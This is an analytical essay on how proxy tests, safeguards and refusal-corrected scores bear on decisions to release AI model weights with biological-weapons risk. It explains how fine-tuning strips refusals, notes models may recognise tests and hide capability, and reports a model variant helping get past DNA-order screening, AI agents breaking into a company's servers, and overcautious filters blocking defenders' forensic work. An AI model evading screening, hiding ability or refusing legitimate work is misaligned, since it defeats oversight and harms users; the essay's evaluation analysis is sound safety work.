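# What Proxy Tests Can Justify About Releasing AI Model Weights: The Case of Biological Weapons Risk

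## Why a weight release cannot be undone, and what evidence exists beforehand

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Meta and OpenAI in the United States publish such models. Most people instead use hosted models, which stay on the servers of the developer or another provider and which users reach through a website, an app or a programming interface. The difference matters greatly when developers consider, before a major release, whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its owner can change it or switch it off. A developer that has published the weights cannot do either to the copies already in circulation, so the case for release has to rest on what the developer can find out beforehand.

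### Weights, fine-tuning and degrees of access

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection AI, has 501.3 billion weights, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file can reuse or adapt the model.

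Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the weights to change how the model behaves, such as by making it better at taking medical notes or at a language that the developer neglected. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of training a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning costs far less, so people who could never afford to build the model can still change it.

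Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access to a model, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and paid API access (sometimes with fine-tuning on the developer's servers), to downloadable weights and finally to weights, data and code without restrictions. For biological misuse, the important boundary is whether outsiders can download the weights. People often loosely call models with downloadable weights "open source", though most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code private.

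### Two layers of safeguards

A model-level safeguard is behaviour trained into the weights, chiefly refusing harmful requests. Reflection AI's account of Beam describes one way to train it. A model receives a request along with a written safety policy and drafts several answers, each with its reasoning. A second model discards the drafts that help with something harmful or refuse something innocent. Another model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy. Reflection AI then trains a specialist safety model on the results, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the caution should end up in the weights and work without instructions. Beam in turn learns from that specialist. On the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

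A system-level safeguard runs around a hosted model, outside the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use software that detects and blocks suspicious biological queries, vet users who want access to advanced capabilities, and monitor how accounts behave, as The Irish Times reported in *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A host can also limit how many requests a user sends, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a user's access, or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). After people used Anthropic's model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", the company said it had banned and reported the accounts involved and strengthened its safeguards with what it learned, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could do this because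 the conversations ran through its own systems.

The weights file includes none of the system-level layer. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that doing so is worthwhile, but anyone who runs the model can trivially leave the filter off.

Anyone who runs Beam unaltered gets the same refusals that Reflection AI trained into it, but users can remove them. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, tested several open-weight models with her team and found that stripping their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". A model picks up most of its knowledge in the long initial training run, and refusal training mostly changes whether the model will share that knowledge. More fine-tuning can reverse that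 change and leave the knowledge intact. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make the process burdensome. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless data weakened refusals by accident.

Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models need serious computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced people. A model with hundreds of billions of weights will not fit on a laptop. But these requirements offer less protection than they seem to, because only one person has to do the retraining. That person can then share the refusal-stripped variant (a copy that no longer refuses), others can compress it to run more cheaply, and users can rent the hardware. CBS News counted more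 than 8,000 entries under a common label for such copies on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models.

### Why release goes only one way

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year and that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If testers had found similar problems in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or removed the copies on other people's machines.

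Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant obstacle for casual users. Removal does little to stop a determined user, who can look for a copy that someone else has saved or re-posted. If the developer releases a corrected version, businesses that build on the model may well install it, but a person who wants the dangerous behaviour has every reason to keep the old one.

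Tse and colleagues call releases "one-directional" because the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close an open one. A developer that wrongly withholds its weights can therefore correct the mistake when better evidence arrives, but if it wrongly publishes them, everyone has to live with the result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every step taken before release more important.

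Even if a developer keeps a model closed, its weights may be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

### What openness offers

Waiting to release a model's weights withholds benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match, so irreversibility alone does not justify always waiting.

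Some research on how models work inside requires direct access to the weights. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, for example, let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. With the weights, outsiders can also check a developer's claims about its model and attack it with the same tools a real adversary would use. A hospital or government office can run an open model on its own premises and keep sensitive records there. Researchers and firms in poorer countries can adapt a system they could not afford to train, and everyone depends a little less on a few companies.

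Defence is the most disputed benefit of open weights. CBS News reported that after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the forensic work as an attack and blocked it. Later that month an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights with open-source software, which began as a challenge to proprietary code and now underlies most of the internet. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, OpenAI among the later ones, and quoted the letter's warning that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a few days later that he disagreed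 with the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that an over-cautious safeguard can hurt defenders, but it applies only partly to biology. A programmer can fix a software flaw by writing code, whereas protecting people from a pathogen also takes vaccines, stockpiles and surveillance, which no model can supply by itself. Still, the knowledge that might help someone make a weapon is often what researchers need to develop a treatment, and a developer that withholds a harmless model deprives them of it without making anyone safer.

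### Proxy tests

The developer therefore needs evidence before release, but can't get the most direct kind. Nobody tests whether a model can take a person all the way to a working biological weapon, because the test itself would be dangerous, might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and could spread the information it was meant to keep from attackers. Researchers instead use proxy tests, which are safe, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous one, and Guerra calls the results "snapshots".

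The cheapest proxy tests are sets of knowledge questions about biology relevant to weapons. Testers mark the model's answers and usually compare its score with an expert baseline, the score human specialists reach. In other tests, the model must work out why a laboratory procedure went wrong. These troubleshooting tests are meant to measure tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally acquire through laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

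Trials with human novices, often called uplift studies, come closer to the real question. Researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how they do on the same harmless or stylised task. Such trials are slow and expensive, and their results are mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, early trials found little or no effect, generally too small to be statistically significant, but had few and perhaps unrepresentative participants. A later trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stood in for acquiring a bioweapon.

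### From a test score to a release decision

A release case has to get from results like these to a claim about the world. Reflection AI, for instance, rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, which by its own definition means that the model causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders and no material expansion of the threat compared with similar open-weight models. No test measures that directly. The argument has to run through four links:

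1. the score that the tested version reached;
2. the ability of the best version that others could make from the weights;
3. the real help that this version would give an attacker;
4. the risk that this help would add to the world.

The developer observes only the score, which can mislead. If the test questions were in the training data, the model will look more capable than it is. Poor prompting, missing tools or refusals will make it look less capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

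It is harder to infer from a test score what the best version others could make would be able to do when the weights are open than when the model is hosted. A host controls which version people use and what they can do to it. A publisher of weights has to predict what strangers will do, and they may remove the refusals, train the model on specialist material and attach better software tools, possibly years later. In cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues write, outside groups have reportedly used additional software around some models to bring out more ability than the tests before release had found. If the developer tested only a refusing model and did little to draw out its full ability, a low score is almost no evidence that the best version others could make would also score low.

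A model's measured ability can overstate or understate how much it would really help an attacker. Guerra points out that getting information from a model is only one small step, since an attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, and manage to use it. A model could do very well on written questions and still leave a novice unable to do the lab work. It could also help in ways that no question set covers, such as keeping a discouraged person going. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical check in which researchers would measure how similar tasks are to one another, and trust a proxy for more distant tasks only after it had predicted results well on similar ones. Its example of adequate prediction is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. That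 is a modest standard, and researchers can check it only on tasks safe enough to run, so whether the proxy also predicts help with an actual weapon remains a judgement.

Whether a model's real help to an attacker adds much risk depends on facts outside the model. If an attacker already has an equally good model, the marginal risk (the risk that this release adds to what is available) may be small. The risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. People other than the developer usually hold this evidence, and intelligence agencies keep some of it secret, so a developer can get everything right about its model and still misjudge how much risk the release adds.

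Most releases come with much less evidence than such an argument needs. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights and reviewed how developers had tested 37 open-weight model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four, and most satisfied none.

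## What must be shown: ruling a danger out or ruling it in

Suppose a developer tests a model and announces that it found no evidence the model could help anyone build a biological weapon. The developer may have tried hard to get dangerous help out of the model, or it may have barely tried. If the burden is to rule the danger in, meaning someone must show that the model has the capability before anybody restricts it, the result gives no grounds for restriction in either case. If the burden is instead to rule the danger out by showing that the model lacks the capability, the result is useful only if the developer tried hard.

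### Why one result can meet one burden and fail the other

Showing that a model has a capability is fairly easy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) points out that a developer can simply demonstrate the model doing a range of proxy tasks. Showing that a model lacks the capability is harder, and only that finding supports publishing the weights. A failure may reflect a weak test instead of a weak model, and a more advanced model might deliberately do worse than it can.

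Tse and colleagues make the same point in terms of bounds. Ordinary tests, in which testers send prompts and read the answers, give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour someone could get from the weights. A high lower bound can rule a danger in, but a low one can't rule it out, because the true figure may be anywhere above it.

The two burdens also require different tasks. To rule a danger out, testers need a task that any dangerous model could do, so that failing it shows the model isn't dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest basic questions about bioweapon development, because a model that can't answer those will hardly guide someone through the whole project. To rule a danger in, testers need a task so demanding that success implies real help. Basic questions are useless for that, since anyone with a good textbook could answer them too.

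As models improve, they begin to answer the basic questions correctly. Those questions can then no longer rule out danger, so testers move to harder ones. But a model might fail a very hard test and still know enough to be dangerous.

### What no successes in 52 questions would prove

If a model gets none of 52 hard questions right, its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 52 failures in a row is (1 − p)^52, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.6%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 5.6%, or roughly one success in 18 attempts. An attacker who can run the model privately can make many attempts, though he also has to recognise the right answer. Testers would need to see the model fail all of 299 questions to bring the bound below 1%.

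The calculation accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the 52 questions are independent draws from the kind of question that matters. If they all concern planning, the bound doesn't apply to laboratory troubleshooting. If the model refused all 52, the bound describes how often the refusing model answers, which matters little to someone who has a version with the refusals removed. Asking the same model version ten thousand more questions of the same sort would lower the bound without solving either problem.

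### How far a pass should lower the probability

A second illustrative example shows how a weak test affects the argument. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model is dangerous. Two versions of the test both have a 5% false-alarm rate, so each flags one harmless model in 20. One version flags 80% of dangerous models, while the other flags only 20% because refusals hide what the models can do.

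Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless, and about 902 of the harmless ones pass either version of the test. With the better test, ten dangerous models also pass, so a model that has passed has a 10 in 912 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.1%. With the weaker test, 40 dangerous models pass, so the chance is 40 in 942, or about 4.2%, which is only slightly below the developer's starting estimate of 5%.

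| Share of dangerous models that the test flags | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 17% |

The right-hand column shows why the same test can be useful for ruling a danger in but nearly useless for ruling it out. An alarm from the weaker test more than triples the probability of danger, from 5% to 17%. So if testers find worrying ability in a model that still refuses, people should take the finding seriously, but if they find none, people should hardly change their minds. Even an alarm from the better test leaves the probability of danger slightly below 50%, so a developer can have good reason to worry about a model without having proved that it is dangerous.

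Nobody knows these rates for real biology tests. Measuring the share of dangerous models that a test catches would require models already known to be dangerous. The 5% starting point is also a guess, and it should rise as models get better. If it were 30%, a pass on the better test would leave about an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, and a pass on the weaker one about 27%. The same testing routine can therefore be adequate for last year's model and inadequate for this year's.

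### How developers handle doubt about hosted models

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that can use a computer terminal and connect to a user's files. OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology is meaningful help to a novice in creating severe biological harm. The company wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could provide this help, but had decided to treat it as High as a precaution. OpenAI used almost the same words when it released GPT-5. Treating ChatGPT agent as High activated additional safeguards, some of which Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, described to Fortune (2025). The agent refuses prompts that might be intended to help someone make a bioweapon, and other systems flag suspicious requests for experts to review.

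Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025. Its policy at the time sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and theft. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly assist people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that a model also needed ASL-3 if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic therefore had to rule the danger out before it could apply only the baseline protections.

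This happened with Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for these weapons, and that some outside testers found it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, so it turned on the protections and kept testing. It concluded that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. Three months earlier, it had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to do without those protections. Developers are evidently willing to say they have ruled something out when they think a model is far enough below a threshold.

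Anthropic has since replaced this rule with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, announced on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* puts capability thresholds that "would call for heightened mitigations" in a table of recommendations for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new policy as dropping the safety levels in favour of "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". He objects that the levels existed to constrain Anthropic. On his reading, the company must still make a case for safety, but failing to rule the danger out no longer triggers a fixed list of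 protections, and much depends on who judges whether the case is strong.

### Why an open release has no equivalent step

If a developer cannot rule out a danger from a hosted model, it should add safeguards, because little is lost if they prove unnecessary. Anthropic expected its filters to block some legitimate requests and use some extra computing power, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

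Almost none of Anthropic's listed protections would work on published weights, because nearly all its defences against misuse are system-level safeguards. Anthropic uses separate models as real-time classifiers of Claude's inputs and outputs, and slower monitoring to find misuse afterwards. It pays outsiders bounties for reporting universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards, and aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new one within days to weeks. Vetted customers can get exemptions from some of the filters.

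The other half of ASL-3 aims to keep the weights secret. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The controls also limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file. None of this can keep the weights secret once a developer publishes them.

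OpenAI faced this problem with open weights in August 2025, only weeks after launching ChatGPT agent, when it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model. A precautionary High rating would have triggered no safeguards that still worked once someone had downloaded the weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company instead asked whether attackers could raise the larger model to High by retraining it, and its safety advisory group concluded from the company's own attempt that they could not. OpenAI was therefore claiming to have ruled the danger out, a much stronger claim than it had needed to launch its hosted agent.

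A developer in doubt about an open release still has options, but all of them involve withholding the weights for now. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. A model gets a full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model as published and for altered versions that others might make. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer can restrict access, release in stages, or host the model while it continues to evaluate the weights. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release.

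### The inability argument

A developer that wants to rule a danger out needs an argument that connects its test results to that conclusion. Engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and railways use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and its structure also applies to biology.

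Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be an infant, who can't steal anything (inability). He might be in jail (control). He might be a man who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security firm might vouch that the diamond is safe (deference), which for AI would mean relying on a credible AI adviser.

Publishing the weights opens the jail, so control arguments fail. Trustworthiness fares little better, because anyone who retrains the model can change the robber's character. Clymer and colleagues think current AI systems fall far short of the credibility that deference would need. That leaves inability, the claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous even if it were open and somebody had removed every restriction. The argument goes in six steps:

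1. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, identifies ways in which people could use an unrestricted model to cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks such that a model unable to do the tasks could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after testers fine-tune it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing as people modify it during the period of use.
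6. The red team is about as good as real users at finding dangerous strategies.

A gap at any step breaks the argument, and several steps are hard even for a hosted model. Clymer and colleagues prefer to fine-tune the model on human demonstrations, in which red-teamers do the proxy task themselves. They trust a model's failure less after reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts when they occur but doesn't directly push the model to find them. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can also fail if there are too few of them, the training goes wrong, or the model is capable of a different approach from the one it was shown. Researchers do not yet understand these conditions well.

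Publishing the weights makes the last two steps harder, because the developer has to forecast improvements in prompting and software tools and leave a safety margin for them. Its red team also has to match everyone who will ever download the weights.

Goemans and colleagues also propose writing down the "defeaters", the specific ways in which a claim could turn out false. They suggest starting from the easiest harmful scenarios, since a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable anything worse. They admit that nobody can list every new kind of attack in advance, so their template also relies on monitoring after deployment, a promise to revise the safety case, and an effective response if a new attack is found. An open-weight developer can revise its safety case, but it cannot see most uses of the model and has few ways to respond. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that the safety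 case for an open system may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability case and warns that such a case might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. Clymer and colleagues are more confident, and think inability arguments can be very strong when the margin is wide. But they give these arguments a weak rating for whether they will keep working as models improve, since a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. If Clymer and colleagues are right, open-weight developers depend most on the kind of argument that will stop working first.

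### When waiting is worth something

A developer that can't yet rule the danger out must decide whether to wait. Economists have studied a very similar problem since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied projects whose environmental costs are uncertain. The standard example is a forest. Clearing it can't be undone, but an owner who preserves it now can still clear it later, after learning more about what it is worth.

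Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets this out with two periods. Suppose the owner leaves the forest standing in the first period and learns its true value before the second. The gain from being able to use that information is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E stands for the expected value, the average over what might turn out to be true. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts. The right-hand term is the result of choosing now, on averages. The difference, called the quasi-option value, is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the same choice he would have made without them.

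An invented example shows how this applies to weights. Suppose a weak test has left a 4% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing the model brings 10 units of benefit, but if it is dangerous, publishing also does 200 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 8 = 2, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation favours release. Now suppose the developer can wait, which reduces the benefit to 9, and run a test that settles the question. It then publishes only if the model is harmless, for an expected value of 0.96 × 9, or about 8.6. With the imperfect test from the earlier example, which has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, waiting has an expected value of about 6.7 if the two tests' errors are independent. If the developer waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected value is 9 − 8 = 1, which is less than it would have got by publishing immediately.

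So waiting is useful only if new information will arrive and the developer is prepared to act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Waiting six months for a better-designed test of a retrained model can provide information that does, whereas waiting just because the subject is frightening does not.

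A developer can get some information only by acting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. When only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger. Supporters of open weights could make the same argument for a release, since thousands of outsiders will find things that the developer's staff missed. But Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to learn, and an exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field. Similarly, a developer can learn much of what it needs to know about danger by giving the weights to a few trusted laboratories. It would learn more from a full release, but too late to use that information on the released model.

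### Delay, rivals and the demand for proof

In a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, Arrow and Fisher treat irreversibility as something that reduces the benefits of acting, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. An irreversible action can therefore still be justified. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often reduces the total benefit and sometimes means missing an opportunity altogether. For example, a hospital that needs a private model this year gets nothing from one that arrives after it has signed a contract with someone else.

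In the invented example, publishing at once beats waiting for the imperfect test only if delay destroys more than about six of the ten units of benefit. But that result depends on setting the harm at 200. If the harm is 60, publishing now is worth 7.6 and waiting for the imperfect test is worth 7.8, nearly a tie. People who agree about the test results and the logic of waiting can still disagree about release because they estimate the severity of the worst case differently. The OECD reports a comparable finding from a study of forests in Costa Rica, where the option to wait justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right.

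A developer may also reply that a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, so holding back would prevent no harm. This is a serious argument if true. But the competitor's model would also supply most of the benefits, so the world would lose little from a short delay, and the developer could use that time to see whether the model appears and is as capable as expected. Without such a delay, two developers who each cite the other's plans could both publish a model that neither would have published alone.

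The last reply is that a demand to rule out danger amounts to a ban on open weights, because nobody can ever prove that danger is completely absent. It is true that nobody can prove this. Clymer and colleagues note that it is hard to rule out later tools making even GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, dangerous, though they think it unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But developers and safety-case writers use "ruling out" to mean showing that the probability is low enough, or the gap wide enough, given what is at stake. The example of the two tests shows that good evidence can lower the probability a long way.

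It is harder to say how low the risk must be. Goemans and colleagues described their threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical level of risk. They left it to others to decide how much risk society should accept in return for the benefits. A developer can at least commit, before testing, to which results would make it withhold the weights. If it decides afterwards, it will be tempted to count any failure by the model as proof of safety.

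## What tests of a safeguarded hosted model show about its weights

If a tester marks a refusal as incorrect, a model that knows the answer but withholds it gets the same score as one that doesn't know it. The difference hardly matters to someone judging a hosted service, because the user gets no answer either way, but it matters a great deal to someone judging the weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b once scored zero on a set of biology questions because it refused to answer them.

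Many developers both publish a model's weights and host the model. The hosted version is the easiest to test because the tester needs no hardware to run it. But its score can differ from a downloaded copy's for several reasons, and refusals are only one of them.

### What the host adds to a score, and what it takes away

Trained refusals and the classifiers that filter a host's traffic both lower a model's scores on dangerous questions, by an amount that can depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship in September 2026, so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of questions about pathogens could easily look like such a user, and would then measure a lower score than a colleague with an ordinary account.

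A hidden system prompt, the host's standing instructions to the model, can lower a score by telling the model to avoid a subject, or raise it by helping the model use its tools well. People who run the weights themselves write their own instructions, and may write them badly. OpenAI warns that the gpt-oss models need a particular conversation format to perform at their best, so testing a downloaded copy with the wrong format can also produce a score that is too low.

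Tools supplied by the host usually raise scores. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that tests models for their developers, had given GPT-6 Astra 61.6% on a test of very specialised biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI corrected the figure to 59.2% because Astra had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison had not. Tools also raised gpt-oss-120b's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 14.9% to 19.0%. But someone who downloads a model can connect a search engine too, so a score with ordinary tools is a fair guide to what people could do with the weights, and a score without them is probably too low.

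A host may cap how many requests a user can send or how long the model can reason, and both limits lower test scores. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 67.1% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.1% at its highest. The number of attempts can matter even more, and someone running a downloaded copy can make as many as they can pay for. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40% in ten attempts and 92% in fifty.

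A hosted model's score can rise or fall when the host makes unannounced updates. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 prompts to measure how models handle biology requests. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144. SecureBio now runs the prompts regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports large changes in models whose names stayed the same. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later. The score of xAI's Grok 4.7 on the hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month. In all three cases, SecureBio found that the number of blocks outside the model had changed, which suggests that the host changed its filters rather than the weights.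 A downloaded weights file doesn't change when the host updates its service, so an old hosted score may describe neither the current service nor the file.

### What 60 refusals out of 100 leave unknown

Suppose a tester asks a hosted model 100 questions. The model refuses 60, answers 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong. If it would have failed every question it refused, its ability on this test is 30%. If it would have got them all right, its ability is 90%. In general, if q is the share of the refused questions that it would have answered correctly, its ability is

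30% + 60% × q.

A report might drop the refusals and give what testers call a refusal-corrected score, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. This equals the model's ability on the whole test only if the model would do equally well on the refused questions, so that q, the share of them it could answer correctly, is also 75%. If q is 40%, the model's ability is 54%. The range of possible figures is as wide as the refusal rate, so correcting for 2% refusals introduces little error, but correcting for 60% is mostly guesswork. The highest possible figure, 90%, is a ceiling only for this set-up, because better prompting might turn some of the ten wrong answers into right ones.

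Safety training targets dangerous material, so the refused questions usually differ from the answered ones. On a test that mixes routine laboratory technique with work on dangerous pathogens, a model will tend to answer the routine questions and refuse the pathogen questions. It might be less accurate on the refused questions, since material on dangerous pathogens is rarer and some developers filter it out of the training data. It might also be more accurate on them, if alarming words led it to refuse easy questions. Marshall and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts so that a model could not do well just by reacting to words such as "weaponization". Without seeing the answers, a tester can't tell whether q is above or below 75%.

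SecureBio ran into this problem when it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a test about pathogens of particular concern, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 had a higher refusal-corrected score, but it refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score reflected only the few it answered. SecureBio's charts fade the points for models that refuse more than 25% of a test and add a warning sign above 90%.

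Another option is to count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives the top of the range. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a case where this mattered. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a hosted model for biology and drug development that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. Infobae reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, but refuses less. On a test of knowledge related to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Both scores are below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, but counting Rosalind's refusals as correct raised its score to 85.0%. Judging the shared weights by Astra's score alone would have badly underestimated their capability.

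Refusals can also be hard to classify. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task, suggested a safer alternative and then did much of what it had declined to do. On one task that involved using biological design software, every run contained a refusal, yet the model still scored above zero. Scoring such replies as zero understates what the user received, and excluding them discards evidence of the model's ability.

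### One checkpoint, several sets of safeguards

SecureBio had much better access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a hosted model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October to several variants of one checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. The variants differed in their safeguards. Some had all the safeguards planned for the public release. Another had the biological classifiers switched off but kept its trained refusals. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI did not release, had neither of these safeguards.

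The differences were clearest on a test called Advanced Screening Evasion. Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences, and the test measures whether an AI agent can get past such checks.

| Variant of GPT-6.2 Astra | Biological classifiers | Trained refusals | Requests refused on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production (three variants) | On | On | 100% |
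| Classifiers off, first version | Off | On | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Off | On, strengthened | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |

If SecureBio had tested only the production variants, it would have seen the model refuse every request. It could not have told whether the model was able to do the task, or whether it would still have refused without the classifiers. With the classifiers switched off, the model refused only about one request in fifty, whereas earlier OpenAI models had still refused every request. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then continued to help, which SecureBio thought could still be useful to an attacker. The railfree variant, which showed how well the model could do the task, scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

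SecureBio reported its early findings on 30 October and received updated variants on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the refusal rate rose from 2.1% to 100% in the updated variants. OpenAI had changed which requests the model refused, and nothing in the results suggests that the model had become less capable. The change improved the hosted product, because a user might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer. If OpenAI had published the weights, the change would have stopped people who ran the model unaltered, but probably not anyone prepared to retrain it.

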